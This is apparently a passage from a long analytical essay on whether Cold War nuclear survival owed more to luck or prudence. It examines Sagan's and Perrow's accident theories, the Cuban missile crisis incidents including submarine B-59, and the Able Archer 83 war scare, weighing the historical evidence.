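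Lewis and colleagues also report how much risk the American armed forces were once prepared to accept. In 1955 an Army office proposed that the chance of a hydrogen bomb going off by accident in the United States should be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. For an atomic bomb it proposed 1 in 125. If the second figure is also annual, it implies a chance of about 8 per cent over a decade (1 − (124/125)¹⁰). The officers who wrote the 1955 report were open about relying partly on chance. Two years later another military body set a far stricter limit for hydrogen bombs, less than one in ten million over a weapon's ten-year life.

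### Why safeguards can cause accidents

In August 2007 an American bomber crew flew between two air bases, apparently without knowing that their aircraft carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles. The political scientist Scott Sagan had studied earlier lapses of this kind in The Limits of Safety (1993), focusing on organisations rather than careless individuals. He tested two theories about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely.

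The pessimistic theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who published Normal Accidents in 1984. Perrow thought that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two features:

- Complex interaction means that the parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand.
- Tight coupling means that one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in to stop the sequence.

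He called the resulting accidents "normal" because the system's structure causes them, even if they are rare and nobody has been especially careless.

High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do hazardous work with very few accidents. They attributed this record to backup systems, intensive training, a habit of learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first.

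Sagan tested these theories on the American nuclear forces, which should have been a favourable case for high-reliability theory because they had money, discipline and an obvious reason to be careful. But he found a series of dangerous incidents in the archives, several of them from the Cuban missile crisis, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He also thought that the organisations had learned less from these incidents than high-reliability theory requires.

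Sagan argues that redundancy, the practice of adding backups in case one part fails, can create new dangers. From 1961 the Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, American commanders would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, as they would have at the start of a Soviet attack.

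Commanders who add a backup sensor to a warning system must choose whether to use it to reduce missed attacks or false alarms, even when nothing crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two independent sensors each miss one real attack in ten and raise a false alarm on one night in a hundred. If commanders treat a report from either sensor as an alarm, they will miss only one attack in a hundred, but they will have false alarms on about two nights in a hundred. If they wait until both sensors agree, false alarms fall to one night in ten thousand, but they will miss nineteen attacks in a hundred. A government that mainly fears a surprise attack will probably accept the extra false alarms.

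The American and Soviet forces were also coupled, since an alert on one side could prompt an alert on the other. In *'People, ideas, machines' II*, Cummings, a former chief adviser to the British prime minister, quotes a passage that treats the two sides' forces as interdependent complex systems, prone to normal accidents, and concludes that "we are fortunate to be here today".

This was also the basis of Sagan's answer to Waltz, which was that nuclear weapons are handled by military organisations rather than states, and that these organisations have routines, rivalries and embarrassing failures to hide. Even a frightened president cannot order the repair of a faulty computer chip he has never heard of. Lewis and colleagues quote Sagan's view that the Pentagon ought to warn new nuclear states about the limits of nuclear safety, and his prediction that it would not, because it would have to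 admit how dangerous its own history had been.

A supporter of Waltz can accept that the incidents happened and still doubt that survival depended on luck. Perhaps the incidents stopped short of war because frightened people wanted to be very sure before they fired. Perrow's theory is hard to test against this reply because it implies that a serious accident will happen eventually, but not whether to expect it in ten years or a thousand. Kalanyos notes that Sagan counted luck among the reasons the Cuban crisis ended peacefully, but did not want to overstate its role.

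### Three meanings of "luck"

Writers on this subject use "luck" for at least three different things.

A good outcome is lucky if it was improbable, as when someone takes a gamble with bad odds and wins. If a crisis had a 60 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war but ended in peace, everyone involved was lucky, whoever was in charge. People who take the same gamble again should judge it by the odds and ignore the earlier result.

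In some near misses, the outcome depended on who happened to be on duty. The usual examples are Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban crisis, and Stanislav Petrov, who judged the Soviet alarm of 1983 to be false. Weiner quotes Petrov as saying, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night."

One kind of luck was that the physical world turned out to be safer than people had good reason to assume when they went ahead. Unlike the other kinds, this luck can't run out, because the facts of nature don't change.

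The luck view of the Cold War depends mostly on the first two meanings, which are easy to confuse. For example, a writer might show that an officer made a brave choice and then conclude that war had been likely.

### Is a sound officer a matter of luck?

Defenders of premise 3 attribute the good decisions to the way armed forces select their officers, and the officers' training supports this view. People mostly praise the training when a trained pilot lands a damaged aircraft, so it seems strange to call a trained officer's sound judgement luck. The good decisions also came from different people in several countries over four decades, which suggests that prudence was fairly common among people in their position.

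Lewis and colleagues answer by distinguishing trained judgement from prudent judgement. Training teaches officers to follow protocol, but in some important cases an officer averted the danger by departing from it. They describe prudent judgement as recognising how much one does not know and having a practical sense of what is possible. They credit Petrov's decision partly to a scientific background that the regular operators lacked. On this account, the Soviet system employed Petrov but had not planned for him to make the right decision.

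I find this convincing only where the rules were clear.

An officer who used discretion well was doing the job if the protocol allowed for it. Only the details of each incident can show whether that was the case or whether survival depended on luck.

Survival can also depend on both training and luck. Suppose that nine in ten officers would judge a false alarm correctly, and that on five occasions only an officer's judgement can prevent a false alarm from starting a war. The chance of avoiding war all five times is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If training raises the share to 99 in 100, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. The dispute is therefore largely about the share of officers who would judge correctly, which nobody has measured.

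*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found that they were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, a worrying tendency in anyone who has to judge an alarm. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, which supports the view that good judgement can be taught. Neither result transfers directly to nuclear near misses, because the officials were not sitting at a warning console with minutes to decide.

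Intuition can also push towards war. Chatham House cites findings by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz that people who feel powerful trust their intuition more, and gives the example of Kennedy's military advisers, who kept pressing for an invasion of Cuba. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) observes that many leaders of newer nuclear powers run personalistic regimes, where institutions do little to restrain their overconfidence. Even if selection and training worked well in Washington and Moscow, they may work less well in such states.

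### A bomb that was hard to build

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the clearest example of a favourable fact of nature in The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (2019). He imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to release nuclear energy, such as passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone with a grudge could then have destroyed a city. Deterrence would have been little use against so many possible attackers, some of them willing to die, and governments could hardly have kept glass and metal away from everyone.

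A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large and expensive industrial effort. Nobody knew this in 1933, when Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The difficulty has since done much to limit proliferation, because governments can monitor enrichment plants and reactors far more easily than they could monitor every workshop if bombs were simple to make.

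Bostrom can still call people lucky even if the laws of physics could not have been different, because they went ahead before they knew how hard it would be to make a bomb. His example does little to weaken premise 3 for nuclear weapons, because people can keep relying on that difficulty. It weakens premise 4 more, because the physics of uranium offers no protection against a different technology.

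Toby Ord, another philosopher, compares two calculations in The Precipice (2020). Before the first nuclear test, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what they had expected. Ord thinks such calculations were not reliable enough to risk humanity's future on, though he does not infer from one error in two calculations that the atmosphere had an even chance of catching fire.

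Ord uses such episodes to argue that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that humanity cannot survive many more centuries at the present level of risk. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from nuclear war. He therefore treats the nuclear record mainly as evidence of how people behave around dangerous technology.

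Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans under Kennedy, has influenced readers in the same circles with The Doomsday Machine (2017). He described how President Eisenhower secretly gave some military commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, and how some of them passed that authority to their subordinates. Some readers who worry about AI conclude that a dangerous system should have as few chains of command as possible, each with plenty of friction built in. Others who have read this kind of history admit that, knowing only how governments handled the weapons, they would have predicted a nuclear war by now.

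## How close the Cuban missile crisis came to nuclear war

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the hardest test for both readings of the nuclear record. Premise 3 is supported by the fact that Kennedy and Khrushchev were both anxious to avoid nuclear war. But on the worst day of the crisis, their forces took several dangerous actions that neither leader had ordered, which favours the luck view.

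In May 1962 Khrushchev proposed secretly stationing nuclear missiles in Cuba, an ally that American-backed exiles had tried to invade the year before. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. President Kennedy privately debated his response for most of a week with a group of advisers known as ExComm. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Soviet ships carrying more missiles turned back. On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and the next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy accepted the first condition openly and the second in secret. On 28 October Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would remove the missiles.

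### What the leaders controlled

Many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike on the missile sites, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an invasion to follow it. Michigan Public (2022) describes Kennedy as under pressure to bomb but still stung by the chiefs' bad advice before the failed Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961. The air force also told him it could not promise to destroy every missile. The blockade he chose instead killed nobody when it began, gave Khrushchev time to think and left the air strike available. In Lindblom's terms, it was a small, correctable step.

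The blockade did nothing about the missiles already on the island, so waiting gave the Soviets time to prepare them. The commander of the Soviet missile division later reported that all 24 of his launchers could fire by 27 October, according to documents translated by the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute at George Washington University.

That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within a few months, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. The historian Sergey Radchenko, interviewed in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), says the two men worked out many details of the settlement.

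The secrecy of the missile trade misled Americans about why the crisis had ended. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) argues that Kennedy sacrificed the truth and his ambassador to the United Nations. Stevenson had suggested such a trade early on, and the press then portrayed him as an appeaser. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that he had edited the explicit deal out of Robert Kennedy's memoir. So for about 25 years, most people who drew lessons from the crisis believed that firmness alone had ended it.

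Kennedy had also prepared for a refusal. Rusk disclosed in 1987 that the president had asked him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official. On a signal from Washington, Cordier would have given it to the UN secretary-general, who would have proposed the missile trade as his own idea. Kennedy could then have accepted it in public. Nobody sent the signal. The account depends on Rusk's memory twenty-five years later. It shows that Kennedy wanted this option, but not that he would have used it. Meanwhile, US forces were preparing to bomb and invade Cuba within days.

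Khrushchev was at least as unwilling to fight. On 26 October the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, sent him a letter raising the idea of a nuclear first strike. Khrushchev was horrified and, as Radchenko told Meduza, talked about it for days, asking whether Castro was out of his mind. Haas (2023) quotes Khrushchev reflecting that month that the important thing was to save those who might still die, not to avenge the dead. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that he had decided to withdraw the missiles before Dobrynin's report of the secret offer reached him. If they are right, each leader was ready to concede more than the other required, which is the best evidence from the crisis for the view that prudence prevented war.

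Khrushchev was careful in getting out of the crisis, but his judgement before October looks worse, because he had created the danger himself. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Radchenko finds no sign that the Soviet leadership ever intended to fire from Cuba, but he describes Khrushchev as comfortable using nuclear weapons for political blackmail.

### Three events of 27 October

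On the morning of 27 October a Soviet anti-aircraft crew in eastern Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals had given the order without Moscow's approval, after failing to reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev. ExComm had agreed four days earlier that American aircraft would attack the anti-aircraft site responsible if a U-2 was shot down. Several advisers now wanted to carry out that attack, but Kennedy decided to wait.

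The first remaining barrier to war was therefore Kennedy's willingness to set aside his own plan. If he had followed it, American bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers, and the next barrier would have been Khrushchev's restraint. Kennedy did not know that the generals had acted alone, so he could easily have taken the Soviet attack as a deliberate escalation. He also told his advisers that American planes would have to respond if the firing continued, so he might not have held back for many more days.

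Around midday Washington time, another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole, strayed over the far east of the Soviet Union. The northern lights had prevented its pilot, Charles Maultsby, from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Sagan recounts in The Limits of Safety that, because of the alert, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads, and that little except the pilots' discipline prevented them from firing.

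Maultsby flew too high for the Soviet fighters and got home with almost no fuel, and the Soviet and American fighters never met. If they had, only the pilots' discipline could have prevented a nuclear explosion near the Soviet border. Soviet commanders might also have mistaken the plane for a bomber or for a last reconnaissance flight before an attack, a danger Khrushchev raised in his letter to Kennedy the next day. There were more barriers to war by that route, because a single aircraft would be an odd first strike and the Soviet leadership would still have had to order a response. The incident probably came closer to a first nuclear shot than to a large war.

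Nobody in Washington recognised the third danger. Besides the long-range missiles that had caused the crisis, Soviet forces in Cuba had 98 tactical nuclear warheads, meant for the battlefield. According to the National Security Archive, 80 were for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 were for short-range Luna rockets and 6 were bombs for aircraft. American analysts saw a Luna launcher in photographs from 25 October but discounted the possibility that it had a nuclear warhead. They mistook the cruise missiles, whose likely targets included the American naval base at Guantánamo, for conventional coastal defence weapons. McNamara learned of these warheads from Soviet veterans at a conference in Havana thirty years later.

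Soviet forces might therefore have used nuclear weapons against an American landing, depending partly on what Pliyev thought he was allowed to do. On 8 September the defence ministry in Moscow drafted an order that would have let him use the tactical weapons against an American attack if he could not contact Moscow, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped to plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given the same permission orally. On 22 October Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion without his nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it categorically forbade him to use the tactical ones without an order.

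The National Security Archive infers from the second message that Soviet commanders had expected to use the weapons, and thinks they would very likely have fired them in their first salvo against a landing. Radchenko disagrees in Engelsberg Ideas, arguing that an unsigned draft shows little and that Pliyev probably had no authority to fire them, though he concedes that a lot depends on the "probably". Repeated prohibitions fit either reading, because a nervous government might forbid something it had earlier allowed or had never decided on.

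Both sides of this argument accept that Pliyev's forces could physically have fired nuclear weapons. The long-range missiles seem to have needed codes from Moscow, but the tactical weapons did not. If the United States had invaded, preventing nuclear use would have depended on Moscow's order and on officers obeying it under bombardment. That obedience might have failed once the fighting cut their communications. Kennedy's decision not to invade, which he made for other reasons, kept the crisis from reaching that point.

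The warheads remained a problem after 28 October. Khrushchev had promised to remove only the weapons that Kennedy called offensive, and the Soviet leadership at first meant to leave the tactical ones in Cuba. Its envoy in Havana, Anastas Mikoyan, proposed training Cubans to take over all the remaining weapons. Castro then ordered his gunners to fire on American aircraft and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan concluded that Moscow could not control its ally. With the leadership's approval, he told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law prohibited transferring nuclear weapons, a law he had most likely invented. The last warheads left by ship on 1 December, and American intelligence did not know what the ship carried.

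### The submarine B-59

The most famous incident of the crisis also took place on 27 October. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left for Cuba at the start of the month, each carrying one nuclear torpedo along with conventional ones. The American navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. It hunted the submarines and dropped practice depth charges, which are loud but nearly harmless, to signal that they should surface. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed and approved this method beforehand, but they did not control what followed from it. Washington had also sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but accounts differ on whether it reached the crews.

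Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard one of the submarines, B-59. He told a Moscow conference in 1997 that the temperature was about 50°C in the compartments and above 60°C near the diesel engines (*Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*). Sailors fainted, and explosions echoed through the hull for days. The officers had unreliable contact with headquarters and followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio.

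The best-known account of what happened next comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) printed his recollections. In Orlov's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, loses his temper while the submarine is still under water, has the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouts that he will sink the American ships even if the crew dies. He then calms down, consults Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decides to surface.

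Arkhipov described a different moment of danger. B-59 had already surfaced at night to charge its batteries when an American plane flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, switched on searchlights and fired its cannon. The lights blinded the captain, Savitsky, and he could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that Savitsky might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had aimed at it or beside it. Savitsky soon saw that the shots were passing alongside. Arkhipov said nothing about his own part and used the word "nuclear" only when mentioning the headline of a newspaper article that had angered him.

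Mozgovoi based that 1995 article on interviews with Orlov. Arkhipov considered it part of a campaign to destroy the Soviet armed forces, so he had a reason to play the incident down. The National Security Archive (2022) reads his speech as implicit confirmation, because the hypothetical dive he described is so close to the story he was refusing to tell. That reading is plausible, but Arkhipov described only what could have happened, which doesn't confirm that it nearly did.

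Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave his version in a 2012 interview with Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the Archive. Like Arkhipov, he said the dangerous moment came while B-59 was on the surface. According to Ketov, Savitsky thought war had begun and called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. In this version, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov's account is second-hand, however, because he was not aboard B-59.

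Two more officers aboard, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also said Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo, though neither saw the exchange on the tower. Peace News, a campaigning paper, summarises the historian Serhii Plokhy's use of their memories. It describes two orders, one under water and one after surfacing. In its version, Savitsky did get down to the control room and ordered the torpedo ready to fire at the destroyer USS Cony, and the signals officer was stuck behind him. Arkhipov, still above, saw the Cony's captain apologise by signal lamp for the plane's behaviour and shouted down to stop the preparations.

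These differences affect how close the crew came to firing the torpedo. If the order never left the tower, several people would still have had to pass it on and carry it out. If the crew had begun preparing the torpedo, little could have stopped them except Arkhipov's shout and any rule requiring a second officer's consent. An American commander's decision to apologise may have mattered as much as anything the Russians did.

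Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, used eyewitness interviews and new Russian publications to study all the submarines. She concluded that bad communications, failing equipment and difficult tactical circumstances might have led their commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Her account is good evidence of the pressure on the commanders, but weaker evidence that any of them gave an order.

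Documents released since then have not settled the matter. The commanders' December 1962 report to their superiors in Moscow mentioned no incident on B-59, although it claimed that someone had fired a torpedo at another of the submarines. The National Security Archive takes the omission as a sign that the commanders wanted to keep the incident secret, but they may also have had little to hide. Radchenko told Meduza that he had hoped to find something in files that the Russian defence ministry declassified in 2022. He found nothing, and said that this doesn't prove the story true or false. He considers the evidence for the Arkhipov story unconvincing because all of it is oral history.

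In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, Voorhees (2023) compared nine published accounts of events aboard a Soviet submarine and found many contradictions. He concluded that nobody aboard deserves to be called "the man who saved the world" and that the peaceful outcome was not due to good luck. The contradictions are a reason to doubt any detailed version, but they do not rule out a serious incident, since frightened people in a hot, dark submarine would probably remember a real one differently from one another.

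It is well established that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, that the Americans did not know this, and that they used practice depth charges. American deck logs confirm that the submarine surfaced on the evening of 27 October, and it is fairly certain that an aircraft then harassed it. Savitsky probably called for the nuclear torpedo, because several crew members said so, although they spoke decades later and may have influenced one another. It remains unclear how far the order got and who stopped it.

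### The story of the two-to-one vote

In the popular version, B-59 could fire only if three officers agreed, and Arkhipov refused after Savitsky gave the order and another officer supported him. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) says the story is usually told this way. Arms Control Wonk (2010) called it the most important vote of the nuclear age.

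None of the accounts by Orlov, Arkhipov and Ketov describes a vote. Orlov mentions a consultation, but he does not report that Maslennikov wanted to fire, and without Maslennikov's support there would be no second vote in favour. The closest evidence for a vote is a statement by Savranskaya, of the National Security Archive, that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. The story of a vote seems to have come from that requirement.

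Arkhipov quoted only the instructions for conventional weapons, which the captain could use on orders from the navy's commander-in-chief or if someone attacked the submarine. If a stricter rule applied to the nuclear torpedo, such as the vote in the popular story, Arkhipov was following procedure and the safeguard worked. B-59 was then safer, and the world less lucky, than people who tell that story suggest. If no such rule existed, his presence matters much more, because only one of the four submarines had the brigade's chief of staff aboard.

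The claim that an American crew on the Japanese island of Okinawa was ordered to launch nuclear cruise missiles has much weaker support than the B-59 story. It depends almost entirely on John Bordne, a former American airman whose account the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in 2015. He said that his missile crew received the order on 28 October 1962, with codes that matched, and that the senior officer, Captain William Bassett, grew suspicious and refused. Bassett had died before the account was published, other veterans of the unit denied that it had happened, and no document confirming the order has come to light. The B-59 story has several witnesses, although they disagree on details. The Okinawa claim should not count as a near miss unless better evidence appears.

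### How large the danger was

Sorensen reported in his 1965 biography that Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at "between one out of three and even". This is the most quoted estimate of the danger, but it concerns war, which might have stayed conventional, and it reached the public through an aide who had also helped to hide the missile trade. Kennedy also did not know about the tactical warheads or the nuclear torpedoes, which would have raised his estimate, or how appalled Khrushchev was at the thought of nuclear war, which would have lowered it.

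Later estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary widely. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that the risk had been small because both leaders were prudent, but still much too large for comfort. Ellsberg came to believe that the chance on 27 October was greater than one in ten.

Historians who have read the Soviet evidence mostly avoid estimating the probability of nuclear war, and they disagree about how close it came. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, argues that "sheer luck" did more than Kennedy's wisdom or diplomacy to save the world, and his first example is the Soviet submarine B-59. Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas, says that nobody can put a number on something that did not happen, yet he endorses another historian's view that the chance of nuclear war breaking out over B-59 was "exceedingly small". Historians could agree about what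 Savitsky did and still disagree about the risk of war, because Kennedy would have had to choose a response if a torpedo had destroyed American ships. A 2002 report in the Lawrence Journal-World said that an attack by the submarine would almost certainly have led to annihilating retaliation, which is far too confident given Kennedy's restraint that week.

### Caution and the length of the crisis

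Deliberate nuclear war was unlikely in October 1962 because Kennedy and Khrushchev were both cautious, looked for a way out, and conceded a good deal to find one. The evidence for this from Washington and Moscow has grown stronger as the archives have opened.

Caution did much less to prevent incidents. Neither leader ordered the shooting over Cuba or the flight over Siberia, and neither knew what was happening on B-59. Caution could keep some incidents from escalating, as when Kennedy declined to retaliate for Anderson's death, and it could end the crisis before many more occurred. If each day at such a high alert carried a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of an incident that neither leader could contain, another week would have carried a chance of about 13 per cent (1 − 0.98⁷). Khrushchev seems to have understood the danger of delay. According to George Mason University, he told a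 visitor from the Eastern bloc soon after the crisis that he had answered Kennedy by radio because he had to act very quickly, and that "this time we really were on the verge of war".

The tactical warheads are the hardest part of the record to attribute to either prudence or luck. Kennedy did not know about them, and he avoided the danger because he chose the less violent option for other reasons. A defender of premise 3 can say that caution makes a leader safer from unknown dangers as well as known ones. But the Joint Chiefs had the same intelligence and recommended an invasion, and a president who trusted them more might well have agreed. Premise 3 depends on leaders being reliably cautious, and many of the people close to the decision in 1962 were not.

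Some of the remaining questions have answers in closed files. The Wilson Center's collection has more than 600 archival records on the crisis, and the 2022 Russian release added material on military planning and on how Soviet troops should deal with foreign vessels. A record of what Malinovsky told his commanders before they left for Cuba would show whether Pliyev ever had permission to fire. The message logs of the Okinawa missile unit could confirm or refute Bordne's story. The Russian navy's files on Operation Kama, its name for the submarine mission, remain secret. They may contain a report by Savitsky, who died without giving a public account, and the written instructions for the nuclear torpedo, which would show whether he needed anyone's consent to fire it.

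## How close Able Archer 83 and the false alarms came

According to a widely believed account, Soviet commanders feared in November 1983 that a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83 was cover for a nuclear attack, while hardly anyone in Washington noticed. The World (2015) reported that a newly declassified document revealed how close the United States had come to "nuclear Armageddon". If the account is right, caution could have done little on the American side, because few people there knew of the danger. In October 1962, by contrast, Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew they were in a crisis and could try to end it.

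### What NATO rehearsed

NATO held Able Archer every year to practise the procedure for releasing nuclear weapons. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff send one another messages about an imaginary war while few troops move. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of manoeuvres with troops in the field.

*The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article by the historian Simon Miles, describes the scenario for the 1983 exercise. In it, proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen draw in the superpowers, and Soviet troops invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On 4 November they cross into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO responds with its own chemical weapons, then fires nuclear weapons at cities in Eastern Europe. When those strikes fail to stop the advance, it launches an all-out attack.

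The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, had watched such rehearsals before, but a few things were new in 1983. NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war, according to a British intelligence summary that the National Security Archive republished in 2025. Earlier exercises had begun with NATO's forces already at general alert. This time, messages sent beforehand raised them on paper from normal readiness to general alert, step by step. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that 170 flights under radio silence had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe for Autumn Forge, and that some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. A Soviet listener would therefore have heard something like the approach of a war as well as its last stage. But the White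 House kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

Relations were already bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, believed they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. A government with six minutes' warning has little time to confirm an attack, so it has a strong reason to look for signs of one before any missiles are launched.

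### The search for signs of attack

Andropov had started such a search in 1981, when he was still head of the KGB. In speeches released by the National Security Archive (2018), he told KGB officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The programme became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 the agency sent its stations abroad a list of things to watch, including evacuation routes for government leaders, the amount of blood in blood banks and the activities of church leaders.

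Many of these were poor indicators, because they also changed for ordinary reasons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, said that stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. An analyst in Moscow could easily give such reports too much weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain sign appears before 95 per cent of real attacks and in 50 per cent of ordinary weeks, and that the analyst starts by putting the chance of an attack at one in 10,000. One report should raise it only to about 1.9 in 10,000. If twenty different signs of the same quality appeared independently, the chance would rise to about 97 per cent (odds of 1.9²⁰ to 9,999). But if a single NATO exercise caused all twenty, together they would be little more evidence of an attack than one sign alone.

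RYaN's influence by November 1983 is disputed. Miles found that it was still a research project, run by a KGB institute that wanted to analyse signs of an attack by computer. Officials were still arguing about which signs to include, and didn't settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. About a month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told his East German colleagues that the central decisions had yet to be taken. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, thought RYaN was a waste of time. Miles concludes that nobody would have trusted RYaN enough to start a war because of it.

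The National Security Archive points out that Kryuchkov also told Wolf that October that some agents abroad were already reporting every two weeks. Both findings can be true, since agents can collect warning signs for a computer that does not work yet. Their reports may well have added to anxiety in Moscow. There is little support for the story that a computer warned the Kremlin of a coming attack. The American review of 1990 did describe a Soviet computer model with 40,000 weighted factors, but the model forecast that Soviet power would fall to 45 per cent of American power by 1984, which is a reason to worry more about the following decade than about an imminent attack.

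### The Soviet alert and General Perroots

Intercepted Soviet communications are better evidence that something unusual happened. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the American air forces in Europe in 1983, described them in a January 1989 memo, shortly before he retired. The State Department printed the memo in an *Editorial Note* to a volume of its official history.

On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. They had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it thirty minutes from readiness. If the order applied to every regiment, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that its crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never carried before. According to a second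 report, which arrived only in December, the Soviet air army in Poland had also gone on alert, and its measures included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

Perroots read the first report on 5 November and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviets were probably reacting to the exercise. Minter asked whether to raise the real alert level of the American air forces. Perroots said there was too little evidence to justify raising it and advised him to keep watching. The alert level stayed the same, and several days later the Soviet air forces returned to normal. Jones and colleagues suggest that the decision not to raise the alert level may have ended the war scare.

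Perroots was less sure how much credit he deserved. He wrote that he did not know what he would have advised in November if he had known what he learned in December. The 1990 review called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The episode is close to what Pelopidas means by luck, because the warning system failed to deliver an important report and that failure may have helped. An equally careful officer with better information might have armed American aircraft in response.

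A precautionary alert would have been dangerous, but it would not have started a war by itself. Soviet commanders would have had to mistake armed aircraft on German runways for the start of an attack, and then persuade the political leadership to strike first. Two CIA officials who replied to Perroots's memo said that another officer in his position might recommend such an alert, with serious escalatory consequences. They also said that the Soviet air forces in Poland and East Germany were the only ones seen at such a high state of alert. Perroots prevented one early step toward a possible war, but several other things would still have had to go wrong for war to begin.

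### The 1990 review against the Eastern-bloc archives

The memo prompted the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, or PFIAB, to examine the episode. This panel of outside advisers read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It concluded in February 1990 that the Soviets had come to see an American first strike as increasingly likely, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to.

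According to Jones and colleagues, the board reported unusual Soviet activity, including helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November, the Warsaw Pact also suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board criticised two intelligence estimates from 1984 that had confidently dismissed the scare as propaganda. It thought their writers had explained away inconvenient facts and should have given the president more than one interpretation.

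This criticism is fair even if the writers were right about Soviet intentions. But the board knew much more about what Soviet forces did than about why. It interviewed no Soviet officials and relied heavily on Gordievsky for the mood in Moscow. Perroots noted that Gordievsky had not known about the military alert. The board admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

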